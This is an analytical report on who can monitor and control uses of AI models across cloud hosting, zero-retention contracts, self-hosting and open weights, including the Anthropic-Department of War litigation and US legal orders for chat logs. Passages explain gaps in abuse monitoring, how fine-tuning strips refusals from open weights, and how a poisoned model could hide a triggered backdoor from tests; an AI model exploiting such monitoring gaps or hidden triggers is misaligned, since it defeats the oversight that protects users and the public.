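Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has two hosting arrangements. In the one for OpenAI's models, Microsoft runs the servers and OpenAI receives neither prompts nor answers. Microsoft's software looks for signs of repeated abuse and may then select a sample of the customer's traffic for review, usually by another AI model and, where necessary, by Microsoft employees. These employees can open only content that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern. They retrieve it request by request, from secured workstations, after a manager approves.

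Approved customers can have the storage and human review switched off, though automated review may continue. They can confirm the change by checking the "ContentLogging" property in their Azure account, which is "false" when storage is off. This gives them a small part of the right to verify, but the value comes from Microsoft's own system, so it would not expose a Microsoft administrator who stored the prompts anyway.

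Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic operates Claude on Azure and processes the data. Microsoft only hosts the model. InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's staff, so a customer's text can leave Azure. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user at a large Dutch bank who says the bank bars the models for this reason.

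| Model and cloud | What the operator stores for abuse detection | Whose staff may read it | Does the developer receive content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Nobody's (automated review) | No |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's, if flagged | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | Nobody's | No |
| OpenAI models on Azure | A sample of suspicious traffic | Microsoft's | No |
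| Claude Fable on Azure | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic's, if flagged | Yes |

Resale makes it harder to find patterns across accounts. If a group of attackers splits its work among Bedrock, Azure and ChatGPT, each of the three companies has a record of only part of it, and their privacy terms discourage them from combining those records.

### Contracts under which nothing is retained

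Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier keep their clients' information. Developers offer some of them zero data retention, a contract under which the developer runs the model but does not store the prompts or answers after processing a request. The developer's servers still have access to the text during processing, unlike with special hardware that hides the traffic from the operator. Classifiers can therefore check each exchange as it happens, and the developer can still block a request or close an account.

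The developer loses the ability to connect one request with another. Suppose one account asks which remote-access software a company uses, a second asks about known faults in that software, and a third asks for a program that copies a mailbox. A security consultant might have good reason to make any of these requests. If the operator discards each request before the next arrives, the detector never receives the combination, and by Ferrando's condition no improvement in the detector can make up for that.

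Anthropic gave this as its reason for requiring at least 30 days' retention on Fable and Mythos from June 2026. The rule was unpopular with regulated businesses, and OpenAI announced in August that it expected to serve its most advanced models without a retention requirement (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)). Both companies have since presented systems that keep the text long enough to find patterns but prevent the developer's staff from accessing it.

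OpenAI's version is Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems search related interactions for signs of misuse.
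3. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can appeal, and may share the underlying text to support its case.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at the start of September, alongside Fable 5.1 (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Anthropic runs the detection over a rolling window of traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes alerts going directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate them, so Anthropic's employees don't need to review them.

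Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the culprit is a thief with a stolen key or a dishonest employee, because the customer is also a victim and knows its own staff. It helps much less if the customer's management is behind the misuse. OpenAI's design handles that case better, since OpenAI also learns that something is wrong. But a category and a severity score are weak evidence for cutting off a bank, and OpenAI's staff cannot read the text to check whether an alarm is real.

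Neither announcement includes a detection rate, and both systems are new. Anthropic planned to introduce its safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it lets eligible customers use Fable with no retention. On Bedrock, this exception lasts until 31 December 2026. So some large organisations have been using one of the most capable models with checks only on single requests, which Anthropic considers insufficient against the most sophisticated misuse.

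No-retention contracts also have exceptions. Real-time classifiers still run on all Fable traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the no-retention arrangement if it finds misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, even under these contracts. It can also end zero retention for a customer on particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It must first tell the customer in writing, and can then store flagged content and have people read it. Because the notice would warn the customer, this power would be hard to use in an investigation that depended on secrecy.

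### What a host can learn from its own records

A company that does not read its customers' content still has invoices, contracts, emails and usage figures. In 2025 Microsoft used such records to investigate a military customer.

In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The review followed concerns from employees and the public about press reports on Israel's use of the company's technology in Gaza. On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

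On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. The investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company and its lawyers never opened the customer's content and relied on business records such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

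Records like these can show who the customer is, which services it buys, how much it uses and in which country. They may also include what the customer told the host's sales staff and engineers. But they cannot show what is in the customer's files. A large amount of data stored in the Netherlands could be millions of recorded phone calls, satellite images or ordinary backups. Similarly, a bill for an AI service such as machine translation does not record what the customer translated or how the model behaved.

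Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian* had sources with information Microsoft could not access because of its customer privacy commitments. Microsoft had its business records in May too, but it found the problem only after journalists published precise allegations. This suggests a host's records are better for checking an accusation than for discovering misuse. It is only one case, and the later investigation also had outside technical help.

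The people who know a customer best may be reluctant to report it. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reports that people familiar with the investigation described Microsoft employees in Tel Aviv with conflicting loyalties to the company and the army. Several of those who managed projects with the army's Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists there.

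Microsoft could cut off the services, but by then the unit had apparently moved the data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes *The Guardian*'s report that the data left the Netherlands within days of the original article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer it to AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft has since promised to review national-security contracts more closely before signing them, and has added a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These measures may bring Microsoft better tips, but they do not let it read what customers store.

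### The customer runs the model on its own machines

Even business records are of little use once a customer runs the software itself. In its May 2025 statement, Microsoft said it has no visibility into how customers use its products on their own servers. It also could not follow the Israeli ministry's work on a government cloud that other companies supplied. Its finding of no violations covered neither kind of use.

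An organisation that runs a model on machines it administers is the operator and holds all four rights. The developer has only the rights that a contract gives it. If the organisation rents the machines, the cloud company can still read the chips' counters and its own billing records. If the organisation owns them, there is no outside host. Classified military networks are the most restrictive case because they also block remote access.

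Airbnb, rather than the Chinese developer Alibaba, operates the Qwen models it uses. It told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another Qwen version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and has paid none.

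The two congressional committees that investigated accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Hosting the model this way also prevents Alibaba from checking whether anybody is misusing it at Airbnb. Airbnb can attach its own monitors, including probes on the model's activations, and a regulator who wanted to inspect those monitors would know to ask Airbnb.

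### Anyone runs downloaded open weights

With open weights, there may be nobody to ask to install a monitor. The downloaded files do not run by themselves, keep a log or contact the developer. Whoever downloads them chooses the program that runs them, and can leave out a monitor because it is additional software.

Suppose a law required developers to release models only in a package with a built-in monitor. A user could extract the weights, load them into another program, and share copies without the monitor. The developer could not restore the monitor with an update, because the copies run without the developer's servers, and could not cut off access by closing an account, because users don't need one. A particular copy could then be monitored only if the person running it agreed to install and keep a monitor, or if an authority found that person and compelled them to.

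AWS's terms exempt OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the data retention that applies to OpenAI's other models on Bedrock. AWS may see little point in monitoring customers who could download the same models and run them elsewhere.

Developers often train open models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal does not create a record for anyone outside or alert a reviewer, as a monitor can. A user who is refused can reword the request and try again in private, thousands of times if necessary. Because the effects of this training are stored in the weights, anyone who has the weights can change them, for example by training the model further on examples in which it complies. The classifiers that protect Claude are much harder for a user to remove because they run on Anthropic's side of the API.

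Criminals already use open models. In November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The agency attributed the rise to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Much of this software was first built to test an organisation's own defences.

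When an attacker uses a model through an illegal reseller, the traffic still reaches the developer's API, so the developer can detect the attack and close the account, even if the name on it is false or belongs to a victim. The developer can't do this when an attacker runs an open model privately, because it receives none of the traffic. The NCSC mentions both routes together, so its statement does not show how many attacks used open models. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so potential victims can still protect themselves without any monitor on the AI.

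Legitimate use of open weights can be almost as hard to trace. In a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Besides Airbnb, the investigation covered the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

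DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. None of that money went to the models' developers. Downloading a model requires no purchase, so, as the committees noted, spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use it. The investigators relied partly on briefings from the companies, which they could not get from users who want to stay hidden.

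The committees' two Republican chairmen used the report to argue for American open models, and their warnings about dependence on China are political judgements. An American model with open weights would be just as hard to trace as a Chinese one.

### The four rights under each arrangement

The table shows who holds each right unless a law or special agreement changes this. A customer can also monitor its traffic under any of these arrangements by sending it through its own gateway.

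| Arrangement | Install | Read | Act | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, and outsiders it invites |
| Cloud company runs the model (Bedrock; OpenAI models on Azure) | Cloud company, sometimes because the developer requires it | Cloud company, within its terms | Cloud company | Cloud company; customers can check some settings |
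| Developer runs the model in another company's cloud (Claude on Azure) | Developer | Developer | Developer; the cloud company can end the service | Developer |
| No-retention contract | Developer | Developer's automated systems, during the request only | Developer | Developer; the customer relies on the contract |
| Logs stored with the customer (the new OpenAI and Anthropic systems) | Developer, with the customer's cooperation | Customer; OpenAI also receives category and severity | Customer and developer | Customer for the storage, developer for the detector |
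| Customer runs the model on its own machines | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Anyone runs downloaded open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

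## Two military deployments compared

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has bought AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic handed over a model and could not monitor how the Department used it. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply its models only through the cloud, with classifiers that it runs itself. Both companies oppose the use of their models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons, so they were trying to enforce similar limits by different means.

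### Claude on the Department's systems

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic later sued the Department. In that case, Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) gives a detailed public account of who could monitor these models.

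The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and makes customers accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the only real-time safeguard was a monitor that recorded a risk score for prompts. It could not block a request or change an answer. Anthropic could not read the scores, so any review of them was up to the Department and its contractors.

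The usage policy was a promise without technical enforcement. By January 2026 the Department's version allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, so it would have had to learn of a violation from the Department, a contractor or the press.

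Anthropic also could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. A delivered model's weights do not change with use, and Anthropic could change the model's behaviour only by training a complete replacement. Cloud companies and the Department then tested the replacement on prompts that imitated real tasks, and the Department decided whether to deploy it. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Once a model was in use, the company had no right to read the monitor's output, act on it or verify that the monitor was working.

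Much of this account comes from declarations by two Anthropic executives, and the company had a strong interest in showing that it had no hidden access. But the government knew its own systems and had good reason to dispute the declarations, and it offered no evidence that they were wrong. The Department had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already used for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

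The lack of access mattered in practice after a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reported that 120 children were killed and described Claude as embedded in the Pentagon's targeting platform. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. A developer that serves its own model could have searched its logs for that day's requests, but Anthropic had no such logs.

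The military has the best chance of finding out, but it is also under investigation. *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault* (Pamuk and Singh, 2026) reported that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. By late June the Pentagon had not acknowledged any findings. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), it had still not released them by 26 November.

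### OpenAI's cloud deployment

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department of War on 27 February, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment in classified environments with three "red lines": no use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The company argues that other laboratories have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, and that its limits are easier to enforce.

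OpenAI keeps control of the safeguards around the model, which it calls its safety stack. These include classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates. It expects to use them to verify independently that the Department respects the red lines. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". If the Department breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

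The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices such as a computer inside a drone. Every request therefore has to reach servers where OpenAI's classifiers can monitor it, whereas a copy on a drone could work without them. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, but a data centre can send instructions to a distant weapon over a communications link, though this would make the weapon slower and less reliable.

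The contract lets the Department use the models for "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had refused. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. On 2 March the company announced an additional clause prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

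A classifier would have trouble enforcing the surveillance clause. Suppose an analyst asks the model to match a list of phone numbers with a list of addresses. Whether this is lawful may depend on the nationality of the people listed, the analyst's purpose and the legal authority for the search. If none of that appears in the request, then by Ferrando's condition no classifier can always tell the lawful version from the unlawful one. A cleared employee could ask the analyst for these details, but OpenAI does not specify whether its staff review individual requests or only advise on how the system works.

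According to the California court's summary, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff on 27 February. The news site The Information obtained and published the memo. The judge quoted the phrase without the reasoning behind it. The memo is weak evidence about how OpenAI's safeguards work, because Amodei was writing about a competitor, hours after the Pentagon had announced that it would cut ties with Anthropic.

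OpenAI's own announcement does not settle the matter either. It describes what the company planned to do and contains no test results. It quotes selected clauses, so an outside reader cannot check:

- whether the classifiers can block a military user's request or only flag it;
- how many violations they miss;
- who reads the alerts, and how much of the conversation they see;
- whether the Department can refuse or delay an update to the classifiers.

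The cleared staff are a partial safeguard because they work inside the system. But the government grants security clearances, so the customer helps decide who may monitor it. Secrecy rules would also make it hard for those employees to report a violation publicly.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's February 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Department systems, through contractors and cloud companies | Cloud only, in classified environments |
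| Monitor | Records risk scores for prompts | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Can the supplier read the results? | No | OpenAI says it can verify compliance, but not what its staff can read |
| Can the supplier intervene? | No | It can end the contract; its power to block requests is unspecified |
| Who controls changes? | The Department tests and approves each new model | OpenAI updates the classifiers |
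| Main limits on use | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions |

### The Department's fear of hidden control

The Department's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage limits. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

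On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic's leaders that the Department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave them three days to accept "all lawful uses". If they refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a status that excludes a supplier from certain government contracts.

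The government's case relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company believed someone had crossed its red lines. He argued that Claude was a "black box" and might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways to gain access or control).

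This fear did not fit the Department's own deployment. The California court found nothing in the government's record explaining how Anthropic could access a model after delivering it. The fear would be reasonable for an ordinary commercial service, where the developer can close an account or tighten a classifier at any moment.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later covered only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". They now warned of "model poisoning", the possibility that Anthropic would deliver an updated model with a hidden flaw.

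Poisoning is harder to rule out than remote access. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a rare phrase or situation appears, and tests on ordinary tasks might never trigger the hidden behaviour. Judge Lin nevertheless rejected the argument. The Department decided when to deploy new models, and it had offered no evidence that its own testing was inadequate. Many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

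That left only the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Judge Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them publicly. They had also acted as if they did not believe their own warning. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The judge ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as the procurement law behind the designation.

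### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic's victory in California did not end its exclusion, because Hegseth had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can review exclusions under that law. The California case concerned Section 3252, a military procurement law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a sensitive system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 act covers actions by "any person", and its list of prohibited conduct ends with the broader words "or otherwise manipulate".

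In April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, and noted that the Department relied on the company for regular updates. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or "the one that everyone knows they will need three months from now", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

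On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion (No. 26-1049) and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes from it. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, a supplier's influence before delivery can be a security risk even if the supplier has no access afterwards.

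The majority also held that the government did not have to prove bad intentions, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Under those definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it to deny a function.

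Anthropic argued that the Department could have chosen a less drastic measure. The judges accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break" over the delay and uncertainty of examining every way the Department's main contractors might use Claude.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing, and in her written opinion she argued that the law covers deliberate, deceptive subversion. A contractor that openly enforces the restrictions in its contract does not fit that description, even if the government dislikes those restrictions.

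The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of Section 3252, because that law defines risk more narrowly. The majority's reasoning did not require Anthropic to have any access to a deployed model. The courts disagree mainly about motive. Judge Lin, in California, found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that they had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

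Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, the government had appealed Judge Lin's earlier temporary order against the designation, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

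### Why enforceable limits look like a threat

Anthropic won in California partly because it could prove that it had no control over the model it had sold. Without that control, it also could not enforce its two prohibitions. The ability to read prompts and stop a forbidden use would have let it enforce them, but would also have made Michael's warning about interference during an operation much harder to dismiss.

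Even small steps towards oversight alarmed the Department. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The California court described this as an offer to allow exceptions, while Michael's memo presented it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". An officer who had to wait for a company's answer during combat would probably agree with Michael.

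An Anthropic executive caused similar trouble by asking a contractor a single question about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. News reports in the court record linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. The company took no action, and Amodei told the Department that it had no objection to that use. A supplier with access to the logs would have reason to ask such questions far more often.

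The Department has a serious argument for keeping control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, contends that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a Washington policy group. Amodei accepts that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Nobody elected Anthropic to decide which operations may go ahead, and an unexpected refusal could lead to deaths.

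But if the Department can remove any supplier that enforces a limit, the limit lasts only as long as the Department agrees with it. The law may not provide a limit in its place, especially if Amodei is right that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The supplier's own check would then matter most when the Department considered an operation lawful and the supplier did not, but the Department would also be least willing to tolerate the check then.

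Days before Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might interfere with its systems, the Department had made an agreement with OpenAI that lets the company update its own classifiers and place its own staff in the loop. If technical access had been the main problem, OpenAI should have worried the Department more than Anthropic did. The clearest difference is that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes". The Department seems willing to give a supplier access when it does not expect the supplier to use that access against the Department's wishes.

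That confidence might not last through a serious disagreement. Suppose one of OpenAI's classifiers blocked a request that military lawyers considered legal. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, good intentions would not protect OpenAI, because it would have used its control of the system to deny a function. Henderson warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". OpenAI's managers would have to consider that risk before they blocked a request or reported a violation.

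## Legal orders for records the operator already holds

A court, a regulator or the police can order an operator to hand over a copy of a log it keeps. The order gives them a limited right to read the log but no access to the operator's machines. In the United States, the procedure depends on whether they want to know who a user is or what the user wrote.

### Subpoena, court order and warrant

The main US law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote for early email and data-storage companies. It gives investigators three kinds of order and requires stronger justification for more revealing records.

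| Order | What investigators must show | What it obtains from an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | That the records are relevant to an investigation; usually no judge is involved | Name, contact details, payment details, times of use |
| Court order | Specific facts that give a judge reason to think the records are relevant and material | Other records about the account, but not the text of chats |
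| Search warrant | Probable cause to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime | Prompts, answers and uploaded files |

As written, the Act lets investigators obtain some stored messages with the two weaker orders. In 2010, however, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and technology companies have generally insisted on one since. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses chats. The request must also identify the account unambiguously and state the period it covers. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids this or a warning would be dangerous or counterproductive. Police outside the United States often have to work through a treaty or another agreement between governments.

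Logs may disappear while investigators prepare an application. Under section 2703(f) of the Act, investigators can require a company to keep an account's existing records for 90 days, and can extend this by another 90 days. They don't need a judge's approval for this, but they cannot read the records until they obtain one of the three orders. Anthropic received seven of these preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

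### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The Act protects messages held by two kinds of company. An "electronic communication service" lets people send and receive messages, and a "remote computing service" stores or processes data for the public. A chatbot company resembles both, but Congress did not have chatbots or anything like them in mind when it wrote the Act.

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that the Act applies. Pfefferkorn points out that courts have accepted for over 20 years that data passing between a person and a website is an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. Some courts have treated search queries as the "contents" of a communication. A prompt is much like a search query, and the model's answer also reveals what the exchange was about.

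Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* largely agreed, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated. The Act protects content at a computing service only if the provider may access it solely for storage and processing. A company that trains new models on its users' chats might not meet that condition.

On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the Act as a reason to keep chat logs sealed in a lawsuit. The finding is narrow because OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy, no police demand was at issue, and other courts do not have to follow it.

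If courts decide that the Act does not cover chatbots, neither its ban on disclosing users' messages to outsiders nor its warrant requirement would protect chats. Users would then have to rely on the Constitution, other privacy laws and the company's own promises.

### The constitutional argument

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search something a person reasonably expects to be private. Under the third-party doctrine, though, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to somebody else, such as a bank. A user gives every prompt to the company that runs the chatbot, so a strict application of the doctrine would leave chats unprotected.

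The Supreme Court has been narrowing the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week or more of a phone's location records from the phone company. Those records reveal a great deal about a person's life, and people can hardly avoid creating them. The Perkins Coie panel argued that both points apply to chats, which record medical worries, beliefs and relationships more directly than a list of places does.

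This argument became stronger on 29 June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had used a warrant to make Google search for every phone within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. Google first supplied locations without names, the police narrowed the list, and Google then identified three users. The Court held that obtaining such data is a search, even when it covers a short period and the user has switched on location tracking. It compared the location history with emails and documents that people regard as their own although Google stores them, a comparison that also fits saved chats well.

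The government could still argue that chats deserve less protection than phone location data. Part of the Court's reasoning was that phone users do not really "share" their location in the sense of wanting a company to see or use it. Chatbot users do want the company's computers to read what they type. The panel also warned that users might have a weaker claim to privacy when an agent passes their data through several companies' tools. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in information he voluntarily gave to Google (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court rules constitutional privacy protections apply to cellphone users location history*). Email seems the better comparison, since an email company's computers also have to process every message, but the Court has not ruled on chats.

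A defendant who shows that a warrant violated his rights may still fail to get the evidence excluded. In Chatrie's case, the trial judge found that the warrant violated his rights but allowed the evidence because the officer had reasonably believed the warrant was valid. The Stored Communications Act has no rule of its own for excluding evidence.

### From a prompt to a person

Most warrants start with a suspect. In 2025 federal investigators obtained one that started with a prompt. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, reconstructs the case from court papers and from reporting by Thomas Brewster of *Forbes*, who called it the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data:

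1. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, was chatting with the unidentified administrator of several child-abuse websites.
2. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and passed on some prompts and replies. They were harmless in themselves. According to Gizmodo, they included a question about *Star Trek* and a poem in the style of Donald Trump.
3. The agent put the text into a warrant application. The warrant told OpenAI to find the account behind it and supply the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations.
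4. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

The government has since arrested a suspect. Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited because it included specific prompts and long replies. A model rarely writes the same long reply twice, so the text was likely to match only one account.

A similar warrant could be much broader. Suppose somebody has used a weedkiller as a poison, and 3,000 people asked a chatbot about that weedkiller in the same month. A warrant for everyone who asked would identify 3,000 people to find one, with no particular reason to suspect any of the others. Lawyers call this a reverse search. Since OpenAI found one account from a piece of text, it can probably list all the accounts that entered a given prompt, but its policy requires the account to be unambiguously identified, which gives it grounds to refuse.

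The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US civil-liberties group, worries that police might also search for users' questions on other topics, such as how to get abortion pills or stay safe at a protest. It wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying, and publish how many orders they receive.

Google's experience suggests that a few such orders can turn into many. After the company began complying with location warrants like the one in *Chatrie*, they grew to more than a quarter of all warrants it received in the United States. The Court left open whether such warrants are lawful and sent *Chatrie* back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was reasonable. A federal appeals court in New Orleans has ruled that the Fourth Amendment prohibits all such warrants.

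### Later cases and published counts

The next notable publicly known federal warrant was an ordinary one, which the FBI used in January 2026 to obtain a man's conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The man was already suspected of a long harassment campaign against a couple. According to Court Watch, the FBI received the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. The FBI also alleges that he used Grok to write a false complaint to the husband's employer.

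Chats now appear as evidence in other kinds of case too. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that *The Washington Post* found them in at least 12 criminal and civil cases over two years. That is an undercount, since OpenAI alone receives far more demands than that.

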